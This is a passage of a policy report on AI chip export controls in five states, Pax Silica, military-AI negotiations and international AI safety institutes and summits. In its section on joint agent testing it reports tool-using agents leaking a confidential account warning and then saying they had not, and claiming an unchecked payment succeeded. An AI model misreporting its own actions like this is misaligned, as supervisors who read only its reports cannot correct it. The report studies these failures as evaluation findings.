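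A second-tier country could therefore still have trained a model above the Korean threshold, but it would have struggled to keep up as training runs grew. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used five times as much compute as the threshold, which would have occupied all 50,000 of a country's chips for almost ten months.

The country cap also did not count chips that approved companies bought. An approved American cloud company could put up to 7% of its AI computing capacity in any one second-tier country, so the cap would mostly have restricted local firms and governments. In Israel, the 60,000 processors that the Nagel committee later proposed would have exceeded the cap even if they were H100s, and each of Nvidia's next-generation chips would have counted as more than two H100s. Estonia had no known plan for close to 50,000 chips.

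Military danger does not explain this ranking. Estonia, a NATO ally on Russia's border, was in the second tier, while nearby Finland was in the first. Taiwan was also in the first tier, although it has no defence treaty with the United States. Taiwan and South Korea both make parts that Nvidia cannot easily replace, which probably helped them, but New Zealand and Norway were in the first tier without such an industry.

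The three second-tier states wanted better access to AI chips. Israel sought promotion to the first tier. The European Commission objected on behalf of Estonia and the other 16 EU members outside the first tier, saying the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The rule would also have divided the EU's single market, because a company moving controlled chips from Helsinki to Tallinn could have needed American permission. Singapore's Deputy Prime Minister, Gan Kim Yong, said in May 2025 that trade talks with Washington also covered access to advanced AI chips.

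On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that the Bureau also promised a replacement. The caps never held back a shipment, so the episode shows how Washington ranked the five states but not how caps would affect AI development.

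Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) was only partly right in predicting that the motives behind the rule would continue to influence the Trump administration. The administration kept controls on China but objected that the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier.

The withdrawal left the older rules in force, under which buyers in all five states could import AI chips without an American licence unless their headquarters or parent company was in China or another restricted country. In January 2026 the Bureau also relaxed its policy on China. It stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H100, and began to judge applications case by case.

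### Taiwan and South Korea: controls on makers

A chipmaker can break export controls without intending to. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by Taiwan's TSMC. The chip matched an order from Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated that more than two million such chips had reached Huawei.

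In June 2025 Taiwan's trade authority added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list, along with about 600 other organisations from China, Iran, Russia and elsewhere. The authority cited arms proliferation and national security. Taiwanese companies now need their own government's licence to send strategic goods to the listed organisations. American rules already stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, so the listing probably matters more for materials, equipment and help building factories. It also gives Taiwanese prosecutors a domestic law to enforce.

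Taiwan has also used chip exports for diplomacy. In September 2025 it announced controls on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office, and suspended them within days to allow talks.

Taiwan also has controls to keep manufacturing know-how at home. TSMC needs government approval for large investments abroad, and in late 2025 officials described an "N-2" rule, under which its foreign factories should be two generations behind its best process in Taiwan. This protects Taiwan's chip industry, which supposedly helps deter a Chinese attack (the "silicon shield"), but the US government wants more of the newest production in Arizona.

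South Korea's position depends on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of this memory to China, and the foreign direct product rule extended the restriction to memory made in Korean factories. South Korea's trade ministry said the effect on Korean companies would be limited because most of their sales were to other countries.

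Korean companies' factories in China were a bigger worry. Samsung makes roughly 40% of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its working memory in Wuxi. Both plants need American machines and spare parts. In 2023 the US government gave them an open-ended exemption from its licensing rules, and in August 2025 it announced that the exemption would end on 31 December. It then approved a year's supplies for 2026, and that approval expires at the end of this month. American officials said they meant to let the factories keep running but not expand or upgrade.

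The annual approval gives Washington leverage over South Korea every December. The Korean government argued publicly that the plants should be left alone because global supply chains need them, and it has reason to avoid any dispute that might delay the next approval. South Korea does police its own technology strictly, but its prosecutions are about protecting Korean companies' lead. Its law treats advanced memory production as a national core technology, and prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing it to CXMT, a Chinese competitor.

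### Singapore's invoices and a fraud case

In the financial year that ended in January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue, or about US$23.5 billion, but shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%, or under US$2.6 billion. Tan See Leng, a trade minister, gave parliament a lower figure of less than 1%. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices and that it almost always ships the products elsewhere.

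| Nvidia's sales, year to January 2025 | Share of revenue | US$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Billed to Singapore | 18% | About 23.5 |
| Shipped to Singapore | Less than 2% | Less than 2.6 |

The gap of around US$21 billion is therefore not evidence of smuggling. An American company may pay through its Singapore office for chips that go straight to a data centre in Texas. But smuggling is easier to hide when the buyer, the invoice and the server are in three different countries.

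In February 2025 Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. They alleged that the men had lied to suppliers about who would use the equipment. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia, and that investigators did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. The transactions came to about US$390 million.

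Prosecutors used fraud law because American chip controls are not Singaporean law. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan said in 2025 that Singapore enforces export controls that countries have agreed on together, but has no legal duty to enforce another country's own restrictions. He added that Singapore would not let companies exploit their connection with it to get around those restrictions. Under this policy, Singapore can punish a dealer who lies to Dell about a server's destination, but it might not be able to punish one who tells the truth to a supplier that is willing to sell anyway.

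Singapore's reasons are legal and commercial. As a trading hub, it could lose its own access to chips if it lets controlled goods be diverted, or China's trust if it enforces every American rule.

### Israel and Estonia: controls through older laws

Israel passed its main export control law, the Defense Export Control Law, in 2007 under American pressure after a dispute over China. Israel had sold Harpy attack drones to China in the 1990s, and it infuriated the United States about ten years later by taking some of them back for work. The law requires permission from the defence ministry to market or export defence equipment, know-how and services. Its stated reasons are national security, foreign relations and international obligations. The economy ministry handles exports of most civilian goods that could have a military use.

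An AI targeting system clearly falls under the defence law. A general-purpose model for civilian customers usually would not, even if it could help someone write malicious software. Coverage depends on a product's purpose and recipient, so the law is poorly suited to controlling models that are dangerous because of their general abilities.

Since the tiers disappeared, Israel has sought a trusted place in American supply chains in other ways. In January 2026 the two governments announced a technology partnership, which the *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026) calls a "cornerstone of the Pax Silica partnership". A good record on protecting American technology would help Israel if Washington restored the tiers. That record is especially valuable given the memory of the Harpy dispute.

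Estonia applies the EU's dual-use regulation, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The EU writes the common list of controlled items, and a commission at the Estonian foreign ministry decides on licences. New entries for quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips took effect in November 2025. Member states had already committed to most of these controls, but Russia had blocked their adoption in the international group that normally updates such lists.

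The regulation has a catch-all clause that is more relevant to long-term AI risk than anything on the list. An exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted product if the authorities say it may contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Since the regulation covers software, this could in principle apply to an AI model. The clause would work only if officials knew about a suspicious buyer in advance, and it would not apply to a model that could escape human control.

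Estonian enforcement mostly targets Russia. Ordinary chips in Russian missiles are a much more immediate concern for the Estonian government than AI processors in Chinese data centres. In March 2023 Estonian police arrested Andrey Shevlyakov, whom American prosecutors had accused of buying electronics for the Russian military.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The Pax Silica declaration is a statement of shared beliefs and intentions, under two pages long, with no caps or tiers. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan reproduces it in full in its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Signatories intend to cooperate on investment security, reduce "excessive dependencies", and build trusted data centres and networks. They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the latest technology. On export controls, they only recognise the importance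 of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules.

The *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, calls the declaration non-binding. That probably made it easier for Singapore to sign, since it can tell Beijing that it has accepted no new restrictions.

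ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Israel, South Korea and Singapore, signed the agreement in December 2025, and that there were 25 signatories by August 2026. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The totals agree if Taiwan takes part without being a signatory, which matches a CNA report that it attended the June 2026 summit as a non-signatory. At the summit, the United States praised Taiwan's manufacturing as vital to the AI revolution. Taiwan makes most of the best chips, but it has not signed, very likely because many members do not recognise it as a state.

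Estonia became an observer on 25 June 2026, the day the European Commission signed the main declaration for the whole EU. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) adds that Estonia signed a "declaration on artificial intelligence". That declaration was almost certainly the separate AI Opportunity statement, which 35 countries have signed, because a country that had signed the main declaration is unlikely to be called an observer.

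| State | Tier in January 2025 | Standing in Pax Silica | Signed the November 2026 declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Second | Founding signatory | Yes |
| Estonia | Second | Observer; the EU has signed | No |
| Taiwan | First | Takes part without signing | No |
| South Korea | First | Founding signatory | Yes |
| Singapore | Second | Founding signatory | Yes |

The main declaration does not contain the word "safety". It lists "frontier foundation models" as one layer of the supply chain, between software applications and networks. It calls for "trustworthy systems", but the surrounding text is about reliable suppliers and protection from foreign influence. The statement that Estonia signed does not mention safety either. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, governments promise a "pro-growth regulatory environment"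 and plan to explore exporting their AI technology together. Members can still pass safety laws, and South Korea's took effect a month after the country signed the declaration.

On 15 November 2026 ten members went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains for "Super Intelligence". According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technology that could give hostile actors military, intelligence or economic advantages, as well as infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and data systems. The article lists theft, disruption and hostile control as the dangers, but not a superintelligence that its own makers could not control.

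The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on "SI security and resilience", which could address the problem. Another group will work on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and seems more likely to discourage safety rules than to write them. Singapore signed the declaration less than two months after joining the call for binding oversight of frontier models. It can defend both decisions, but its delegates to these groups would have to raise safety concerns themselves.

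So far the initiative has produced few results. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the November declaration leaves its implementation open, and that the United States has announced a $250 million fund without any record of how much it has committed. The most useful project for controlling chips may be a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama, with grants of up to $50 million. It would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to identify risky ones. Bean suggests such tracking could help enforce controls on AI chips. If it worked, governments could also use it to see who was gathering enough chips for a very large training run.

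Pax Silica has already sharpened the rivalry with China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reports on a draft American letter warning signatories that they cannot also join China's competing AI framework. That would be awkward for Singapore, which was still considering China's invitation in September. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. The commentary shows how Beijing wants others to see the agreement, but it isn't evidence that the agreement has made Chinese companies work faster or less carefully.

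### Reasons other than catastrophe

None of the five governments is known to have cited the risk of advanced AI escaping human control as a reason for chip controls. Taiwan cites weapons and national security, South Korea wants stable business for its companies, and Singapore wants to protect its reputation and its access to chips. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said his country joined Pax Silica because the economy is changing and a digital nation needs to keep up. Erez Askal, the head of Israel's National AI Directorate, said the San Francisco Declaration would "ensure Israel's technological leadership" (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, 2026).

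The gap is most striking in Singapore and Taiwan, whose governments have named the relevant dangers in other settings. Balakrishnan warned the United Nations about loss of control over AI, but has discussed chip exports in terms of law and trade. Taiwan's digital ministry identifies a rush to deploy untested systems as a risk, but the trade authority gave no such reason when it added Huawei to its export control list. Different offices handle chips and AI safety, and the officials who license exports have long dealt with missiles but have almost no experience with AI models.

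The Biden administration came closer to a safety argument. It defended the January 2025 rule partly as a guard against catastrophic misuse, arguing that powerful AI could help hostile actors develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The rule would also have required companies seeking security approval to protect model weights from theft, but it would not have required buyers to show that they could keep their own models under control. A licence could include that condition, along with tests for dangerous capabilities before the buyer used a very large number of chips. In their public objections to the rule, Israel, Singapore and the EU asked for more chips but not for these safety conditions.

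## International agreements on military AI

Export controls limit who can buy AI chips, but no binding international rule deals specifically with how armed forces use AI. Governments have tried to agree on limits through an American-led declaration, the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits and United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The law of war still applies to weapons that use AI. For instance, armed forces must distinguish soldiers from civilians and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

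### Promises without penalties

The United States announced its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023. By that November, 47 states had endorsed it, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023).

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* calls on states to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and test systems throughout their working lives. States should also be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, and should check that systems that keep learning have not lost their safety features. That check would be relevant to the adaptive AI that Estonia plans to develop with Finland and NestAI. An early version of the declaration also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear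 weapons, but the American government removed this before other states endorsed it.

The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) calls it a blueprint for a growing consensus, not a treaty.

South Korea and the Netherlands started the REAIM summits. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a "call to action" in The Hague in 2023. A similar number backed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. The Seoul document was more specific and included a provision on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

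Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Particle News reports that 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed a non-binding set of 20 principles, and that the United States and China declined. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, so ten more have joined since. The United States had endorsed the Seoul document 17 months earlier, under a different president.

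Some policymakers still see non-binding agreements as a step in a longer process of building norms, according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. This is plausible for practices such as testing, which armies have their own reasons to adopt, but less so for limits that would take away a military advantage.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Of the three efforts, only the UN talks could lead to a binding treaty. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A new protocol would bind the states that joined it. But the parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto.

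A group of government experts has met since 2017. In 2023 it agreed on a "two-tier approach" of banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulating the rest. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. By then 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention, wanted to start negotiations based on the experts' work, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). These states had endorsed versions of the text written before the final session, where the United States and Russia weakened it.

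At the convention's review conference in November, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the plan was weakened during the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

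The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended this as a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Red Cross's position is more convincing, because Russia and the United States can still veto both the instrument's content and its legal form.

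A majority of the parties may be able to get around the veto. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that the UN must convene a negotiating conference if a majority, at least 65 parties, agrees to a proposal for a new protocol. The 70 parties that wanted negotiations in September would be enough, if all of them were willing to go ahead without the major military powers. Any treaty they wrote would not bind the states that stayed out.

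The UN General Assembly cannot impose binding rules on weapons, but it decides by majority and records how each state votes. It has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The 2025 resolution urged the Geneva experts to finish their work with a view to future negotiations. It passed in committee by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

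Other resolutions cover military AI more broadly. South Korea and the Netherlands introduced the first in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the 2025 version passed in committee by 166 votes to 5. It urged states to work on the opportunities and risks of military AI and planned a three-day meeting to exchange views. Israel voted against it, along with Burundi, North Korea, Russia and the United States. American diplomats said the resolution could lead to a global regime with centralised control over AI.

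On the same day, the committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, to approve a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. It calls on nuclear-armed states to make sure people keep ultimate control over nuclear weapons. This is the UN resolution that most directly addresses the danger of AI starting a war no leader chose, and it was far more divisive than the general resolution.

### Where the five states stand

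The next table combines official lists, voting records and monitoring by campaigners. Human Rights Watch lists the states that opposed or abstained on the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2024) and 2024. UN members missing from these lists probably voted in favour, because most states took part. *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) lists 12 opponents of binding rules. Its title refers to a ban, but the campaigners track support for any legally binding instrument, which could restrict some weapons and ban others.

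Most of the reasons come from the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a collection of governments' views. Estonia did not send its own reply in time, although the European Union did, so Estonia's reason comes from its 2025 defence AI strategy.

| State | Political Declaration (2023) | A Coruña principles (2026) | UN votes on autonomous weapons | Binding rules (January 2026) | Main stated reason |
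|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Unclear | Not endorsed | Abstained in 2023 and 2024 | Opposed | Existing law is sufficient |
| Estonia | Unclear | Not endorsed | Probably for in 2023; abstained in 2024 | Opposed | It cannot accept weapons inferior to Russia's |
| Taiwan | No known invitation | No known invitation | Excluded | Excluded from the talks | Not asked |
| South Korea | Endorsed | Endorsed | Probably for in both years | Opposed | Rules must balance humanitarian concerns and military necessity |
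| Singapore | Endorsed | Endorsed | For in 2023; probably for in 2024 | Not among the opponents | Small states need international law to survive |

In November 2023, the South China Morning Post named Singapore and South Korea among the endorsers of the Political Declaration. Press reports at the time did not list every endorser, so it is unclear from them whether Israel and Estonia joined.

UN officials asked only member and observer states for their views on autonomous weapons, which left Taiwan out. Taiwan is also absent from the voluntary agreements, but there is no record of it turning down an invitation to join them. It could still adopt similar rules on its own. In 2009 its legislature wrote two UN human rights treaties into domestic law, although the UN would not accept Taiwan's ratification of them. Taiwan's civilian risk framework leaves defence rules to other bodies, and the measures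 in the Political Declaration would be a reasonable starting point for those rules.

Estonia's change between 2023 and 2024 may reflect a difference between the two resolutions. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the UN to collect governments' views, while the 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York, outside the Geneva talks and their consensus rule. Israel openly opposes moving the subject out of Geneva, arguing that separate initiatives could fragment the work. South Korea also wants Geneva to remain the "central and unique forum", but it probably voted for the 2024 resolution.

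Israel's role in the November outcome is uncertain. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) named Israel, the United States and Russia as arms producers whose opposition had weakened the agreement. An updated version published about three hours later, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), named only the United States and Russia.

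Singapore joined the weapons convention in March 2024, so it can take part in any negotiations. In its reply to the UN, it said that AI behaving unexpectedly in a weapon could cause "unintended escalation", friendly fire or unlawful harm to civilians. Singapore's reply links autonomous weapons to escalation more directly than Israel's or South Korea's does.

### What counts as a human decision

Under Estonia's defence AI strategy, a person should make the final decision on lethal force. This does not rule out autonomous weapons, because the ministry counts kill switches and presets as ways of making that decision, and an autonomous weapon can have both.

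Suppose an Estonian unit sends ten drones to destroy tanks in an area five kilometres by five kilometres. If a person must approve each attack, every drone sends back an image and waits for an answer. With a kill switch, a drone picks a target and attacks unless the operator stops it, perhaps within ten seconds. With presets, the operator decides before launch what kind of target the drones may hit, where and for how long, and the drones then choose the targets themselves.

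| Form of control | What the person decides | If jamming cuts the radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | Whether to hit this target | The drone does not attack |
| Kill switch | Whether to stop an attack | The operator cannot stop it |
| Presets | The type of target, area and time | The drone attacks within the preset limits |

The difference matters most when something unexpected happens. The software might misidentify a tractor as a tank, or a tank crew might try to surrender 20 minutes after launch. Someone approving each attack has a chance to notice. So does someone with a kill switch, but they may have only a second or two per target if several drones choose targets at once. The officer who set the presets made the decision before any of this happened.

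Presets can still seriously limit an autonomous weapon. Ireland, which wants a binding treaty, also proposes limits on targets, duration and area for the autonomous weapons it would allow. A drone that may attack only tanks, in an empty forest, for ten minutes is much safer than one that may attack any vehicle in a county all day. Estonia's strategy does not specify how narrow the presets must be, so it could allow either drone. Requiring a person to approve each attack does not guarantee careful judgement either. Israel reportedly checked some targets in Gaza for only 20 seconds.

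Israel and South Korea make weaker commitments to human control. Israel told the UN that no rule of international law refers to human control over weapons, and that such control "is not an end in and of itself". It considers control useful in some situations for obeying other rules. South Korea wrote that "a degree of human involvement is not necessarily a requirement" for complying with the law of war, and that the need for it depends on the case. But it wants armed forces to keep a responsible chain of human command throughout a weapon's life.

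These claims are about what international law requires, while Estonia's statement is about national policy, so they are not directly comparable. Israel could hold its legal view and still require its own soldiers to approve every strike. Its legal view is also hard to dispute, since even Sri Lanka, which strongly supports a treaty, agrees that existing law does not specifically require human control. Sri Lanka sees this as a reason to write a new rule.

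The practical differences may be small. All three governments could accept the preset drones if the drones reliably distinguished tanks from tractors. Estonia's wording would rule out a weapon with no human limits, but South Korea might accept such a weapon if it could obey the law of war. South Korea and Singapore both support banning autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, but using such weapons is already illegal, so that ban alone would add little.

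### Do threatened states accept weaker limits?

The voluntary agreements are poor evidence on this question because endorsing them commits a state to little. South Korea helped found REAIM and has endorsed its latest principles, yet it opposes binding rules. Refusing to endorse them is more informative. Reuters reported that Israel took part in the 2023 summit but did not sign the call to action, and it is also missing from the A Coruña list. Positions on binding rules are stronger evidence, since those rules could take weapons away from an army. General Assembly votes fall in between, because they create no obligations but can help start negotiations that might.

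On this stronger evidence, states under greater threat do seem to want weaker limits. Israel, Estonia and South Korea all face a declared enemy and oppose binding rules. Singapore, which has no declared enemy, does not oppose them. In the 2024 vote, six of the 15 abstentions came from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, all of which see Russia as their main threat. Ukraine later endorsed the A Coruña principles, which suggests that a country at war can accept voluntary principles more easily than steps towards a treaty.

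Finland and Pakistan are exceptions. Finland has a long border with Russia but did not abstain in 2024. Pakistan faces a larger and richer enemy in India but has long called for binding rules. A threatened state may want strict limits if it expects its enemy to build better autonomous weapons. Israel, Estonia and South Korea hope that technology will make up for having fewer soldiers, so strict limits could take away an advantage.

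They also have arms companies to protect. Idarand (2023) noted in *Reining in Autonomous Weapons* that many Estonian firms work on military robots, drones and swarms, and that international rules would affect their opportunities. Britain and Australia also oppose binding rules, though neither has an enemy on its borders. Singapore's arms industry is much smaller than Israel's or South Korea's, so the country's more open position could reflect weaker commercial interests as well as a lower threat.

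## International AI safety institutes, summits and scientific panels

The talks on military AI cover only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Governments discuss loss of control and mass-casualty misuse elsewhere, through a network of testing institutes, a series of summits, two scientific panels and a UN dialogue. None of these can order a developer to do anything, and the only treaty in the area, the Council of Europe's, is about human rights.

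### The network that dropped "safety" from its name

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched what is now the International Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists its first members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They first met in San Francisco that November. In their mission statement, they promised "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*).

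The International Network of AI Safety Institutes still has the same ten members, but its name and purpose have changed. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes American aims in more political terms, saying that the American institute takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

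The new name could be cosmetic, since a test of whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent is the same under either name. The International Network's first guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), is better evidence of what the members can agree on. It explains how to choose existing tests, get a model's best performance and mark the answers automatically. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task.

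The tests that matter most for catastrophic risk are those of a model's tendencies, its abilities as an agent, and whether it helps novices make a weapon. Whether a model would resist its operators depends on the first two, and the best way to test the third is to study novices using the model. It makes sense to begin with the simplest tests, which new testers will probably run first. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the Network's members will turn to agents next. But the Network is now two years old and has no agreed guide to the harder tests.

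### What Singapore and South Korea tested together

Members have also run joint tests, starting in 2024 with mathematics, reading and general knowledge. The third exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, in nine languages, while Britain led the work on cyberattacks. In Singapore's part, one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. The two models that marked the results disagreed with human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient.

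The Singaporean and South Korean institutes then ran their own test, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). Each institute designed six routine tasks involving private information, such as welcoming a new employee, booking a flight or publishing help pages. Each then ran all twelve tasks on its own software, ten times for each of three agents. A fourth model played the human user and graded each run by answering yes-or-no questions about whether the agent had done the job and whether it had protected the data.

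In one task, an assistant had to arrange a meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes included a reminder, meant only for colleagues, to consider suing that company.

The agents did everything correctly and safely in 27% (189 of 703) of the runs that finished within the set limits. They met most of the individual requirements but usually failed at least one. The table shows the share of runs without any failure.

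| Agent | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by South Korea | South Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | South Korea's tasks, run by South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 15% | 21% | 20% |
| B | 58% | 35% | 36% | 32% |
| C | 23% | 27% | 19% | 18% |

Most of the paired results are close, except those for Agent B on Singapore's tasks. Agent B protected the data almost perfectly in both set-ups but made more ordinary mistakes in the Korean one. An institute that relied on a single set-up could have badly misjudged the agent's competence.

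Some failures are relevant to loss of control. An agent handling a refund worked out that it must not tell the customer about an internal warning on the account, then did so and reported that it hadn't. Another said, without checking, that a flight payment had gone through, and put the unconfirmed flights in a calendar. These look more like errors than deception, but anyone who supervised the agents only by reading their reports would have missed both.

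The institutes did not name the models they tested, so the results cannot help a regulator or a buyer choose between products. People checked only a tenth of the runs. Good results also don't rule out more serious harm, since an agent that keeps passwords out of an email might still help someone attack a power grid.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain named the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They mentioned problems of control as well as misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

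South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which set innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a further statement, but China attended without signing. The statement described dangers more specifically than any other document in the summit series, including models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

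The ministers also wanted to work with companies on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. Governments never agreed on any, so Singapore's Tan Kiat How was still proposing capability thresholds in September 2026.

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit when it hosted in February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which listed safety among many aims but did not describe any catastrophic risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government instead objected that the statement did not deal adequately with national security.

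The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a list of endorsers, does not contain the word "safety". Its section on trust recognises the importance of "security in AI systems" and "industry-led voluntary measures". The rest is mostly about access, skills, science, energy and growth. Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States, China and Russia.

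| State | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Estonia | Through the EU | Through the EU | Through the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | No | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The number of signatories tripled as the warnings disappeared, probably in part because they disappeared. The government of a country with poor internet access and no frontier developer has more use for a declaration about computing power than for one about models that copy themselves. The Trump administration could also sign in New Delhi because the text did not call for any action by American companies.

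Israel endorsed warnings about control of AI at Bletchley and again in Seoul, but none of its national AI plans since then has repeated them. Israeli officials evidently knew about the problem, so a lack of information does not explain the omission.

### The promises companies made in Seoul

The Seoul summit also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, China's Zhipu AI and the Korean companies Samsung and Naver, and four joined later. None of the twenty comes from Israel, Estonia, Taiwan or Singapore.

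Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its models throughout their development and use, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. It would explain how it planned to keep risks below these thresholds and what it would do if a model came too close to one. If it could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to assign responsibility for this work internally and to explain how outsiders, such as governments, take part in their assessments. Each was supposed to publish a safety framework covering severe risks before the Paris summit.

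The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, and the signatories' record on it is mixed. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them among the twenty signatories. xAI had published only a draft.

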